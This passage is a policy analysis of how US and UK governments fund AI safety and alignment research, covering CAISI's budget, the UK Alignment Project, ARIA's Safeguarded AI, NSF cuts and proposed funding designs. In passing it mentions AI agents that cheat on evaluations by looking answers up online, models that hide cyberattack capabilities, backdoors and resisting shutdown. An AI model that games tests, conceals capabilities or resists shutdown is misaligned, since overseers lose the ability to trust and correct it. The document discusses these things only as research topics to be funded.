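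CAISI also now shares federal testing with at least three other bodies. On June 2, 2026, President Trump ordered the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency to develop classified tests of what advanced models can do in cyberattacks. The NSA's director decides when to share the results with AI developers and researchers. CAISI leads only unclassified evaluations.

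### A ceiling of $10 million

President Trump's first outline for fiscal 2026 proposed cutting NIST by $325 million and did not appear to mention the centre, according to Axios' *Trump budget proposes big cuts to tech and science agencies*. Congress instead raised NIST's budget to $1.85 billion. Under the explanatory statement accompanying the law, quoted by the budget tracker Federal Budget IQ, NIST was to spend "no less than $55,000,000" on AI research and measurement, including "up to $10,000,000" to expand its AI work through CAISI.

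The first phrase sets a minimum for AI at NIST, but the second sets only a maximum for CAISI. NIST could have given CAISI $1 million and still followed the instruction, so the statement reserves no money for CAISI. The act, as printed in the Congressional Record (2026), gives the statement the same standing as the usual report from House and Senate negotiators. Agencies normally follow such reports because the committees that write them also decide the next budget, but courts do not usually enforce them.

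Funding also moved slowly. In June 2026, with just over three months left in the fiscal year, the executive branch was reviewing NIST's spending plan for that year, according to a timeline in *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026).

For fiscal 2027 the administration wants to raise CAISI's budget to $27 million while cutting NIST's overall budget by more than half. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* gives the centre's existing budget as $11 million rather than $10 million, probably because of inflation. NIST added $0.947 million for inflation to its total AI budget of $56 million. If CAISI received all of the inflation money, adding that and the requested increase of $16.053 million to its original $10 million would give exactly $27 million, and NIST's other AI work would stay at $46 million.

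The next table shows how NIST would spend the increase.

| Use | Amount ($ million) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Pay and benefits | 5.08 | 32% |
| Research and development contracts | 2.96 | 18% |
| Other services from outside the government | 2.13 | 13% |
| Communications and utilities | 1.92 | 12% |
| Equipment | 1.83 | 11% |
| Grants | 0.83 | 5% |
| Everything else | 1.30 | 8% |
| Total | 16.05 | 100% |

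The money would pay for 34 new posts, including five research scientists, five evaluation scientists and two cyberattack specialists. NIST had 93 posts for all its AI work in fiscal 2026 and did not list CAISI's separately. The new scientists would earn about $144,000 or $169,000 a year. Leading AI companies pay experienced researchers several times as much, so CAISI may struggle to recruit them even with a larger budget.

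NIST gave Congress one measure of what the increase would achieve, the number of published reports on advanced models. It expects eight in 2027 with the extra money and four without it, and 12 instead of five by 2029. In the first year each additional report would cost about $4 million, although the money also pays for work that never becomes a public report. NIST sent Congress these targets in April, two months before it was first reported that CAISI had to stop publishing.

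It is unclear how much of the increase Congress will provide. The House Appropriations Committee described its fiscal 2027 bill as investing in AI, quantum technology and advanced manufacturing, but that description doesn't show how much CAISI would receive. In November, more than a month into the fiscal year, the Associated Press still reported the centre's funding as $10 million a year.

### Why testing does not replace alignment research

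A tester usually has a particular model and a deadline. Suppose a company gives CAISI a model three weeks before its release, and the testers want to know whether it could help someone break into a water utility's computers. They can build a copy of the utility's network and let the model attack it. If it succeeds, the company can add safeguards before the release. A scientist who wants to know why training gives models goals that nobody intended may need years and still not find out, and no company is waiting for the answer before a release.

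CAISI has written on its research blog about AI agents that cheat on evaluations. If an agent looks up the answers to a test online, the tester can correct the score and complete the evaluation without finding out why the agent learned to cheat.

When the same scientists test models and do research, testing deadlines tend to take priority. An institute with 20 scientists who each work 46 weeks a year has 920 weeks of work available. If each test takes ten scientists four weeks, twelve tests use 480 of those weeks and leave almost half for research. If companies released twice as many models, the tests would need 960 weeks, leaving no time for research. Grants to universities are safer, because the institute cannot reassign a professor to test a model.

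CAISI seems to make few research grants, if any. NIST does not list funding outside research among the centre's tasks, and only 5% of the requested increase is for grants. CAISI helps run AI Forge, but it also works with outsiders without funding them. For example, it has a cooperative research agreement with OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software. Under such an agreement, a federal laboratory can share staff and equipment with a partner but cannot pay it.

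NIST does pay for some outside AI work. In 2024 it awarded $6 million to Carnegie Mellon University for a centre on testing AI. It later announced $20 million for two centres that the nonprofit MITRE will run, one for manufacturing and one for cybersecurity, according to Manufacturing Dive. Together the two awards were worth more than twice CAISI's yearly budget, but neither was for alignment research.

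### Britain's institute and its alignment fund

The UK AI Security Institute is part of Britain's science and technology ministry. The Associated Press puts its budget at about eight times CAISI's, which would be roughly $80 million a year. It can therefore afford separate teams for testing and research. Its scientists have built free software for evaluating models, run joint tests with CAISI and studied how to keep AI systems under control. They also mentor the outside researchers the institute funds, according to Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost*.

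Those researchers include the winners of the Alignment Project, which the UK AI Security Institute launched in summer 2025 with £15 million. The institute's *Our priority research areas* sets applicants two broad questions: how to stop AI systems from doing dangerous things even if they try, and how to design systems that do not try, which is alignment in the strict sense. None of the five American programmes described earlier focuses mainly on the second question.

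In February 2026 the institute announced more than £27 million (roughly $36 million) for about 60 projects, an average of about $600,000 each. The total is about three times what Open Philanthropy, the largest charitable funder in the field, gave to technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024, as estimated in Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. Open Philanthropy is also Transformer's main funder.

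The grants usually range from £50,000 to £1 million, according to the UK government's *The Alignment Project*, and winners can also get computing power and mentoring. The institute invites people from many disciplines, including cognitive science. Few of the grants are as large as the sums Myers estimated were needed to move medical researchers to a new subject, but the additional support may attract people whom the money alone would not. It is too early to know how many winners have changed fields, or whether the research has succeeded.

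The fund also needed more than one institute. Its backers include two other British public funders, UK Research and Innovation (UKRI) and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), along with Schmidt Sciences, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and Anthropic. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, as Quinn reported for the technology site DIGIT. That is about a fifth of the money in the first round and almost half of the fund's growth from £15 million to £27 million. The Alignment Project is therefore a joint programme, much like AI Forge. The main difference is that the lead institute treats alignment as its own job, so it has staff who can recruit the other funders and judge the proposals.

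Canada's AI Safety Institute is also a backer. By joining a foreign fund, a small institute can support alignment research without finding its own expert reviewers or running its own competition. The arrangement works less well for research that a country wants to keep secret or limit to its own citizens.

### Safeguarded AI

Britain's largest single commitment to AI safety research outside the institute is probably Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at ARIA. ARIA pays for ambitious research that may fail, somewhat as DARPA does, but is not part of the military. The programme aims to get mathematical guarantees that an AI system will behave safely in a particular setting.

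Suppose an AI system controls part of an electricity grid. Engineers first write a mathematical model of the grid and a precise safety requirement, for example that no line may carry more power than it can handle. The AI then proposes a plan and a proof that the plan meets the requirement in the model. A simpler program checks the proof and blocks the plan if it finds an error. Nobody needs to know the AI's goals, because the program checks only the plan.

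This approach works only as well as its model of the grid. If the engineers forgot that lines carry less power on hot days, a line could fail even though the proof was correct. Writing a complete safety requirement is also much harder for an AI that advises a government than for one that controls a grid. The approach could make some uses of AI safe without explaining why a system learned the wrong goal, so it does not replace alignment theory.

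ARIA put a large sum into one approach, while the Alignment Project spread a smaller sum over about 60 projects. Britain therefore has some of the variety that Nelson and Kitcher favoured, partly because it did not give all the work to one institute.

The next table separates operating budgets from research funding. It converts pounds at $1.34, the rate in Transformer's report on the launch of the Alignment Project, and does not adjust for inflation.

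| Body or programme | What the money covers | Amount ($ million) | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, at present | Staff and testing | Up to 10 | A year |
| CAISI, as requested | Mostly staff, testing and contracts | 27 | Fiscal 2027 |
| Other AI work at NIST | Research, measurement and standards | 46 | Fiscal 2026 |
| UK AI Security Institute | Whole budget, which may include some grants | About 80 | A year |
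| Alignment Project | Grants to outside researchers | More than 36 | First round |
| Safeguarded AI | Research programme | 79 | Whole programme |

Adding the British rows together could count some money twice, because the institute's budget may already include its contribution to the Alignment Project, and ARIA also contributes to that fund.

### Dependence on ministers

A single institute gives Congress, companies and the public one place to ask whether anyone is working on a problem. It can also keep experts together for years, which is hard for a committee whose members have other jobs. But it makes research on a subject depend heavily on whoever runs the institute.

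CAISI lost two directors in 2026. The department hired the first in April and dismissed him within days, according to the Associated Press. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). NIST's director, Arvind Raman, has run the centre since then alongside his main job.

Control was also moving to the White House. The Commerce secretary had invited Michael Kratsios, OSTP's director, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, to manage the centre with him, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information. In October the administration planned to move three of CAISI's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official blamed problems coordinating with the Commerce Department.

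The Associated Press reported that some people argue the move could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. That is plausible, since the USGCRP had the most influence when senior White House officials took part. But those officials were coordinating research budgets, while CAISI judges products from companies the White House wants to succeed. Critics fear that officials could tone down its findings to please the industry. The restrictions on publishing make this fear harder to dismiss, because outsiders who see neither the reports nor the test results cannot compare them.

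Britain's institute depends on ministers too. In February 2025 they changed its name from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute, which suggested a turn towards crime and national security. Yet the institute launched the Alignment Project a few months later, and it describes misaligned AI as a risk to "collective security". The UK government also argued that solving alignment would help the economy by making people more willing to trust AI. So CAISI's focus on security does not by itself rule out alignment research. NIST narrowed CAISI's mandate much further by telling it to concentrate on risks it can already demonstrate.

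### How reliable an institute has to be

The invented example of three agencies can be used to judge how much this dependence should count against an institute. Each agency had $20 million, none funded the shared topic, and their research was worth 198 in total. Suppose Congress takes $10 million from each and gives all $30 million to a new institute that works only on the shared topic. The total value rises to 291, the same as under a central planner.

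Then a new minister tells the institute to work on one agency's mission topic instead. That topic gets $40 million, the other two get $10 million each, and the shared topic gets nothing again. The total value falls to 180. This is worse than having no institute, because the extra money for one topic adds little benefit and the other agencies have lost half their budgets.

Congress should create the institute if the chance that it keeps to its purpose is more than about one in six, assuming these are the only two outcomes. The required chance rises to 28% if each dollar the agencies spend on mission research also does as much for the shared topic as ten cents of direct spending.

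The example may make an institute look better than it would be in practice. It assumes that the scientists choose good projects, but they could all commit to the same mistaken theory. It also assumes that the agencies had no plans for the shared topic. A real agency might stop a small alignment programme when the institute opens, because the subject is now the institute's responsibility. It might then be slow to restart the programme if the institute changes course.

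### Dependence on companies

An institute that tests unreleased models also depends on the companies that make them. Because CAISI's agreements are voluntary, a company unhappy with a critical report could give the testers less time with its next model. That risk would give the centre a reason to soften its criticism even without pressure from a minister. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support, according to the Associated Press, so at least one large company sees some benefit in a stronger tester, though it might not welcome every result.

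Britain's arrangement creates another conflict, because companies that make advanced models also help pay for the Alignment Project. OpenAI's contribution, though small for the company, is large enough that its withdrawal would leave a noticeable gap in the fund. The government's call for proposals lets partners consider funding projects above the usual £1 million limit, which could give wealthy companies more influence over the biggest grants. The institute could reduce the problem by publishing which partner paid for each project and who chose it.

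Alignment theory depends less on companies than testing does. A mathematician can study on paper why training favours one goal over another, and can check many ideas on small models that anyone can download. Some results will need to be confirmed on the largest models, which only the companies can provide, but a public institute could fund much of the work before it needed access to them.

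## What happens when one agency's budget or priorities change

A field with several funders should be less vulnerable to a change in one funder's budget or priorities than a field that depends on a single institute. Events at NSF since 2025 have tested this. The defence agencies kept funding AI safety research, and DARPA started a new programme. But they would struggle to replace NSF, which provides most of the federal money for basic computing research at universities. Having many funders also gives little protection against a White House policy that applies to all of them.

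### A cut that Congress refused

For fiscal 2026 President Trump requested $3.9 billion for NSF, 56.9% less than the year before, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Science Foundation (NSF)* (2026). His request would have cut NSF's computing directorate by 65% from its 2024 level. Congress instead provided $8.75 billion, a cut of about 3%.

The President requested nearly the same cut again for fiscal 2027. At that level, NSF expected to fund 7% of the proposals it received instead of 18%, according to the House Science Committee. A House subcommittee proposed $7 billion, a 20% cut (FABBS, *House Subcommittee Advances FY27 Budget for NSF*, 2026). In November, Senate Republicans published a draft with a modest increase (McKenzie, *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed*, 2026). The two chambers have until December 11 to agree, when a stopgap law expires.

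So far, NSF's main protection has been Congress rather than other agencies. In *Hard Times at the National Science Foundation*, Widder (2026) argues that the agency's standing collapsed in the executive branch while the appropriations committees kept defending it. Widder has spent a career making the case for NSF, but the spending laws support this claim.

### Money that did not reach ordinary grants

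NSF withheld $1.4 billion that Congress had intended for research, about a fifth of its main research budget, according to a New York Times report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Diverted $1.4 Billion in Science Funds* (2026). In August, the agency was on course to make about 6,100 new awards in fiscal 2026, 46% below the average for 2021 to 2024 and the fewest since the early 1980s, according to a Chinese summary of a *Nature* report (文, 2026, *美国NSF发放新拨款数量40年来最少*). An NSF employee told *Nature* that most of the withheld money was for a programme of large research challenges in fields such as advanced materials and AI.

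Part of the fall came from a change in how NSF pays. It used to spread many grants over several years' budgets, and now it usually pays the whole amount at the start. For example, a programme with $6 million a year that makes three-year grants of $200,000 a year can start ten grants each year and have 30 running at once. If it switches to paying each new grant's full $600,000 upfront, it still owes $4 million that year on older grants, so it can start only three new ones. It can start six or seven the next year and ten again the year after. This part of the decline should be temporary, but the recovery would do little for students who needed a grant in 2026.

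Congress had tried to protect each field. The agreement accompanying the 2026 law said that no NSF directorate should lose more than 5% compared with 2024, according to the *FY 2026 Final CJS Appropriations Analysis* (2026) from COSSA, an association of social science organisations. Widder (2026), in *IMHO*, compared that limit with NSF's spending plan and found that all six directorates that fund traditional disciplines, including computing, lost more than 5%. Together they lost $860 million, or 16%, although Congress had given the research account the same amount as in 2024. Widder's figures for the other disciplines imply that computing and the mathematical and physical sciences together lost roughly 7%, so computing probably did better than most.

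The directorate for technology and partnerships, which works more closely with industry, gained 46%. Officials told *Science* they suspected some of the missing money was for X-Labs, a $1.5 billion plan to give individual teams $10 million to $50 million a year. An alignment institute might be able to compete for an award that size, but a professor with two students could not.

How many AI safety projects lost money is unclear, because NSF does not count them separately and some researchers may not know they were affected. According to Widder, staff received an internal memo with orders to withdraw award recommendations without telling the applicants. A proposal on deceptive models could have passed review and then lost its recommendation without the applicants finding out. The first Safe Learning-Enabled Systems projects began in 2023, so if they last three years, their researchers are probably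 at greater risk from a shortage of new grants than from a cancellation.

### Why it pays to call research AI

The White House's cuts would have affected some subjects more than others. The table shows NSTC's figures for how NSF's part of the NITRD crosscut would have changed, in millions of dollars.

| Category | 2025, estimated | 2026, requested | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | 549.4 | 412.0 | −25% |
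| Large-scale data | 218.3 | 97.7 | −55% |
| Robotics and autonomous systems | 53.6 | 18.6 | −65% |
| Software | 66.1 | 22.8 | −66% |
| Cybersecurity and privacy | 109.9 | 32.2 | −71% |
| Communication networks | 197.8 | 52.2 | −74% |
| Computing infrastructure and applications | 206.6 | 40.3 | −80% |
| Five other categories | 560.2 | 160.6 | −71% |
| Total | 1,961.9 | 836.4 | −57% |

The total excluding AI would have fallen by 70%. Congress rejected the request, so these figures show what the administration wanted to protect, not what happened to the research.

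A study of how attackers plant hidden backdoors in models could reasonably count as either AI or cybersecurity. If NSF had been funding 18% of proposals in both categories and then made the cuts in the table, a researcher's chance of success would fall to about 5% in cybersecurity and 13% or 14% in AI, assuming the number of proposals and the size of grants stayed the same. Cybersecurity researchers would have a reason to apply under AI instead, which they could do without changing their experiments, until the chances were equal at about 12%. By then, more than half of the cybersecurity applicants would have moved, and about a tenth of the AI grants would pay for work that used to be called cybersecurity.

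Agency staff have a similar incentive to connect their work to AI. In a letter to researchers, the head of NSF's computing directorate presented several of its initiatives as direct support for the White House's AI plan. The 2026 request would have raised AI's share of that directorate's budget from 35% in 2024 to 82%, based on NSF's AI figures and the Congressional Research Service's directorate totals. Funding for everything else in the directorate would have fallen by 90%. The biology directorate would have lost more than 70% of its budget while its AI spending rose from $20 million to $50 million. A manager trying to save a biology project would therefore have reason to look for an AI component in it.

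The result also depends on how AI research funding is counted. NSF's own total for AI research would have risen by 3.1% between 2024 and the 2026 request, to $655.2 million. In the NITRD tables, NSF's AI category would have fallen by 25% over the same period, or by 37% if the AI work that NSF reports under other categories is included. An official could use these figures to argue either that the administration had protected AI research or that it had made deep cuts.

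The AI label protects AI research in general, so it may not do much for safety. In July the government pledged $5 billion for AI in scientific research, while overall federal research funding was set to decline (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). Researchers who use AI to discover new materials could benefit far more than those who study what the AI has learned. Alignment theorists also draw on mathematics, logic and economics, and NSF's support for those subjects would have shrunk sharply.

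### How much depends on NSF

Federal AI research looks well spread across agencies in the NITRD crosscut. In the 2026 request, the defence agencies, NSF and the Energy Department together have about three quarters of the AI category, and each has less than a third. University computing research depends much more on NSF. The next table compares the two, using NSTC's figures for AI and two tables from the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics for universities, *Federal obligations for research performed at higher education institutions* and *Federal obligations for basic research performed at higher education institutions*.

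| Funder | AI category, 2026 request | University computing research, 2024 | Basic university computing research, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence, including DARPA | 32% | 20% | 11% |
| NSF | 22% | 60% | 81% |
| Energy | 22% | 5% | 5% |
| All others | 24% | 14% | 4% |

Economists summarise such shares by squaring each one, adding the squares and dividing 1 by the total. The result is the number of equal funders that would make the field just as concentrated. With each department counted once, that number is about 4.6 for the AI category but only 1.5 for basic university computing research.

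If NSF cut all its computing research by 54.7%, the reduction the President wants for the whole agency in 2027, the AI category would lose about 12% of its money. Basic computing research at universities would lose 44%, or roughly $395 million a year. To make up the difference, the Defense Department would have to spend five times as much on such research as it did in 2024. These figures cover all computing, and AI safety may depend on NSF somewhat less now that AI Forge exists. But alignment theory is basic research, and NSF is the most likely federal funder for university researchers who work on it.

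### Could another agency take over a cancelled project?

In an invented case, a French computer science professor at an American university has a three-year NSF grant to study why training sometimes gives a model a goal that nobody intended. NSF stops the payments after the first year. The professor has a temporary visa and two doctoral students, and publishes all the code.

DARPA understands the problem, but it mainly funds techniques that the military could use. The professor could not lead an AI Forge project without permanent residence. An American colleague could lead one if the idea fitted a current challenge and the university had not already chosen another proposal for that round, but the project would last only a year.

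The Energy Department funds some basic computing research at universities, but its biggest AI effort is the Genesis Mission, which links supercomputers, scientific data and AI models to double the productivity of American research within a decade, according to the House Science Committee. CAISI probably wouldn't pay for the research, though it could use the results in its tests. NIH would ask which disease the work might help treat.

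Secrecy would be a bigger obstacle for some other projects. If the professor were studying how models hide their ability to carry out cyberattacks, an intelligence agency might be very interested but might also classify the work. The professor and any foreign students would then have to leave the project, and companies and hospitals could not read the results.

If one agency withdrew its funding, a project on robustness would have better prospects than one on a topic with fewer funders, since several military programmes fund robustness research. Splitting funding across agencies therefore gives the least protection to questions that already have the fewest funders. Kyle and colleagues likewise found that government agencies rarely took up unfamiliar diseases.

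An agency willing to replace the lost funding would still need time to hold a competition and negotiate contracts. A doctoral student who loses a salary may join a company in the meantime, and a small field can lose much of its expertise this way even if its funding later returns.

### When every agency moves at once

The case for having many funders assumes that their risks of withdrawing are mostly independent. Suppose four agencies each provide a quarter of a field's money, and each has a one in five chance of withdrawing in a given year. If they decide independently, the chance that all four withdraw is one in 625. Now suppose each agency's risk is still one in five, but half of it comes from a one in ten chance of a White House order that all four must obey. The chance that the field loses all its funding is then slightly more than one in ten, and adding four more agencies would barely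 reduce it.

The President's fiscal 2026 request would have cut the AI category at several agencies at once. Compared with 2025, it would have fallen by 25% at NSF, 23% at the defence agencies, 18% at the Energy Department and 41% at NIH. The 2025 defence amount included $100 million of extra funding, without which the defence cut would have been 11%. NSTC also notes that agencies tend to spend more on such research than the President requests. Zhang (2026) reports in *Multiple science agencies escape Trump’s proposed cuts* that Congress then reduced NSF's budget but slightly increased funding for NIST and the Energy Department's science office.

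A president can change grant rules at many agencies at once without a vote in Congress. In August 2025 President Trump ordered senior appointees to review agencies' discretionary awards, according to the House Science Committee. An alignment researcher who disliked this review at NSF would face it at NIH too. The order also favours institutions with low overhead costs, such as buildings and electricity, so a university with high overhead could be at a disadvantage with every agency that follows the order.

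NSF and the Energy Department separately tried to cap what they pay for overhead. Congress stopped them with one provision, which also covered the Commerce Department and NASA, according to the American Institute of Physics. Congress can therefore protect several agencies at once, much as the White House can disrupt them.

*Under Trump, NIH funding disruptions have evolved. Here's what the numbers show* (Kim, 2026) reports that NIH has had serious disruptions too, although its total budget suggests that little has changed. *Top U.S. science funder slows research grants to universities* (Garisto, 2026) reports that NSF has also slowed grants to certain universities, for unclear reasons. If a university falls out of favour with the whole administration, its researchers gain little from having several agencies to apply to.

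A change in priorities could do similar damage less visibly. In September 2026, NSF's acting head told researchers in *NSF Leadership in a New Golden Age of Science* (Stone, 2026) that the agency's direction was consistent with the White House's latest research priorities memo. That memo no longer named interpretability and robustness as priorities. NSF's broad mission should make it the agency most willing to fund unfashionable safety questions, but its staff may now find that harder. In April, the President had also dismissed all 22 members of NSF's oversight board, removing a group that might have objected.

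DARPA receives the same memo, but it had already started AI Forge. Its staff can continue the programme as long as they have money and their superiors agree. Earlier commitments like this can protect a subject for a while after the White House loses interest. But AI Forge's projects are short, so a university team could finish one before the priorities change again.

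## Ways to organise funding so that neglected questions are covered

The most direct way to fund neglected safety questions would be a pool of money that agencies could spend only on them. The main AI bills of 2025 and 2026 do not include one. Several would instead make CAISI permanent, mostly as a testing centre, and none appears to have become law by early December 2026.

The table compares the pool with four other designs.

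| Design | Who decides | Authority needed | What it repairs | What it leaves | How to game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety line in the crosscut, with a list of projects | Each agency | An instruction from OMB and OSTP | Nobody can see which questions lack money | Agencies may ignore the gaps | Relabel ordinary work as safety |
| Joint budget review | OMB, with OSTP | The President's existing powers | Guidance reaches agencies too late | Congress can change every request | Offer cuts that Congress will reverse |
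| Pool for uncovered questions | A board | An appropriation with a set-aside | No agency pays for shared questions | The board may choose badly | Close a programme so that the pool pays for it |
| Lead institute that makes grants | Its director | A law that lists grants as a duty, and money | The research is nobody's main job | Ministers can redirect it | Count testing as research |
| Independent funder | Its trustees | A charter and several years' money | One White House order can affect every agency | Congress can still end the funding | Trustees favour their own colleagues |

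### What a safety total could hide

OMB and OSTP could add a safety line to the NITRD crosscut next year, but they would first have to define safety research. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, offers a start. It defines interpretability as how well people can understand and explain how a model reaches its outputs, including the causes of deceptive behaviour. It also defines adversarial robustness, but does not define alignment alongside them. Both definitions describe a property of a model, so budget officials would still need a rule for deciding which projects mainly aim to improve that property.

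Suppose agencies reported $300 million of AI safety research, about 11% of the $2.8 billion they requested for AI in fiscal 2026. The next table shows how much of the $300 million would remain if their figures were as unreliable as those in earlier reviews.

| Source of the error rate | Money rejected or in doubt | What remains ($ million) | Share of AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 0% | 300 | 10.6% |
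| Nanotechnology risk research, all audited agencies, 2010 | 17% | 249 | 8.8% |
| Nanotechnology risk research, NSF only, 2010 | 37% | 189 | 6.7% |
| NIH's largest computing awards, 2009 | 86% | 42 | 1.5% |
| Climate programmes at six agencies, 2017 | 94% | 18 | 0.6% |

The nanotechnology audits are probably the best guide, because they also covered research on the risks of a new technology. In both audits GAO rejected or doubted about 18% of the projects. The climate figure comes from a much stricter test, which counted only programmes mainly about climate change. Agencies may also have left out relevant work, so the real amount could be higher.

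Misclassified spending distorts the figures for small subjects more than those for large ones. Suppose agencies spend $200 million on robustness and $5 million on alignment theory, and officials wrongly file 5% of the robustness money under alignment theory. The alignment theory figure rises to $15 million, three times the real amount, and Congress could conclude that the funding gap was closing. If the agencies published a list of projects, outsiders could find the mistake.

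### Reviewing budgets together

Even with accurate figures, agencies could spend as before, so OMB would have to put pressure on them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* explains how this could work for interpretability. The National Science and Technology Council would make interpretability a priority in the national AI research plan, and OMB would tell agencies to follow the plan. DARPA and NSF would then request money, and Congress would decide whether to provide it.

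If each of those four steps independently had a 70% chance of success, all four would succeed only 24% of the time. The second step has already proved unreliable, since the White House put interpretability in one annual memo and dropped it from the next.

A joint review like the USGCRP's in its early years could make neglected questions more likely to be covered. OMB and OSTP would send agencies a list of questions in the spring, ask what each planned to do about them, and compare the answers before the agencies finished their budget requests in September. If every agency had left out alignment theory, OMB could tell NSF to include it.

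Agencies could resist. NSF might offer to pay for alignment theory by cutting a popular programme that it expected Congress to restore. DARPA might use the list's wording to relabel a project it had already planned. OMB would need staff who could tell relabelled projects from new ones by reading their descriptions, and the review would probably last only as long as senior officials cared about it.

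### Bills to make CAISI permanent

Congress could make an institute harder to redirect by writing its job into law. The *AI Security and Innovation Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would do this for CAISI and rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Members introduced the bill on June 18, 2026, and the House Science Committee approved it a week later, the latest step listed in AIP's *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026).

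Under the bill, CAISI would test advanced models, help improve their security, support voluntary standards and compare American AI with foreign rivals. It would also have to research how to measure what AI systems can do. The bill does not list grants to outside researchers among the centre's duties. A general clause lets the director take other actions that the centre's work requires, which might include making grants, but it would not oblige the director to make any. The director could also decide whether to publish test results.

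The bill would authorise $20 million a year for fiscal 2027 to 2032, but the appropriations committees can provide less. The authorised amount is already below the $27 million that the administration wants for 2027. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that Obernolte, the bill's sponsor, called the amount "insufficient" and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million a year, then withdrew it, saying that nobody could yet know how much the centre needed. The bill would let CAISI pay up to 15 experts as much as the Vice President earns, and the centre's legal basis would expire after five years.

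The Obernolte and Trahan draft would authorise more money over a shorter period: $100 million a year for three years, plus licence fees from organisations that audit AI companies. CAISI's authority would then end, according to Roll Call. The Commerce secretary would still appoint the director, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026). The centre would also have to set up a system for companies to report serious incidents, another urgent task that could take staff away from research. A mathematician starting a five-year project on alignment theory could not count on the centre still existing at the end.

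More money for CAISI has support in both branches of government. OSTP director Michael Kratsios has told lawmakers that it would benefit from more resources, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. But to become a lead institute for neglected questions, CAISI would also need a duty to fund research on them. Congress could require it to spend, say, 30% of its budget on outside grants for such work.

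Other bills have made less progress. Senators Todd Young and Maria Cantwell reintroduced a bill to authorise CAISI on February 26, 2026, according to the Office of Sen. Todd Young's *Young, Cantwell Reintroduce Future of AI Innovation Act* (2026). The bill would also create a prize programme and require audits by GAO and inspectors general, according to congress.wiki's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026). Representative Ted Lieu's broader bill, which includes a similar centre, went to committee in April and has stayed there, according to BillTrack50's *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026).

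A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, ban superintelligent AI, and pause advanced development until the department had set safety rules. The bill was unlikely to pass Congress when they unveiled it in September, as Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban.

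The sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Sanders and Casar), says the department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as resisting shutdown, but does not mention research grants. Inspectors would need a reliable way to tell whether a model had lost such a capability or was hiding it, and research on deceptive models receives little public funding. The department could therefore create strong demand for alignment research without funding it.

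Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were working on a narrower bill, which Cruz said would address catastrophic biological or nuclear risks, according to Semafor. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the bipartisan talks had stalled by late September. Any bill that has not passed both chambers by the time this Congress ends in early January will lapse.

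### A funder outside the agencies

An independent funder could keep supporting research on a question after the White House told every agency to drop it. To make the funder independent, Congress would have to create it by law, give its trustees fixed terms and provide several years of funding in advance.

A bill that Representative Kevin Kiley introduced in December 2025 would have the National Academy of Sciences write ethical principles for AI research and design a grant programme for safety, according to congress.wiki's *Ensuring Safe and Ethical AI Development Through Safe AI Research Grants* (2025). The academy would have a year to send Congress a budget, a timetable and a way of choosing grant recipients. Congress would then have to decide whether to fund the programme. Industry could gain too much influence over the principles, according to the same page, which lists no progress on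 the bill since its introduction.

NSF might be able to cover some neglected questions without a new law. The Federation of American Scientists' *Team Science needs Teamwork* describes a plan for independent "Tech Labs", which seems to have grown into X-Labs. One model for the plan is the focused research organisation, a temporary body that works like a start-up to build a tool or dataset that a whole field needs. The nonprofit Convergent Research has launched ten. Its head, Adam Marblestone, tells founders to be as concrete as possible about what they will build, and says that proposing to investigate a question is not enough.

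A team could meet that standard by building a public collection of models with known hidden goals that researchers could use to test ways of detecting deception. Alignment theory fits the standard less well because nobody yet knows what to build.

Sam Rodriques, who developed the idea of focused research organisations with Marblestone, describes other kinds of independent laboratory. Some are open-ended institutes, which would suit theory better. Others are umbrella organisations that identify the gaps in a field, choose teams and pass grants on to them. If NSF funded an umbrella organisation in AI safety, scientists outside government would decide which gaps to fill. NSF would still choose the organisation and could refuse to renew its grant. If NSF provided five years of funding up front, as Marblestone and Rodriques originally recommended for focused research organisations, the money would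 last through at least one presidential election.

### How a $100 million pool could work

Suppose Congress sets aside $100 million a year for important AI safety questions that agencies do not cover. Unspent money carries over, so nobody has to fund weak proposals to meet a spending deadline. Staff, a public list of gaps and an audit cost $4 million, which leaves $96 million for research.

A nine-member board writes the list of neglected questions. Five members are researchers from outside government, and the others come from NSF, DARPA, NIST and the Energy Department. A question qualifies if outside experts rank it as important and agencies spend less than $5 million a year on it, according to their project lists.

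For each question, the board names one agency to run the competition and pay a fifth of the cost. A Senate text in the Congressional Record (2025) assigns responsibility in a similar way. It would give DARPA's director 90 days to identify research on subjects including the detection of hidden behaviour in AI models, and to start work on interpretability with other agencies. Because the text names one official and a deadline, Congress would know whom to question if the work were not done.

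The first year's awards might look like this, with amounts in millions of dollars.

| Question | Agency in charge | Why the agency might care | Agency pays | Pool pays | Awards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment theory | NSF | It supports basic science | 12 | 48 | 40 |
| Oversight of more capable systems | Energy | It uses AI to make discoveries | 6 | 24 | 20 |
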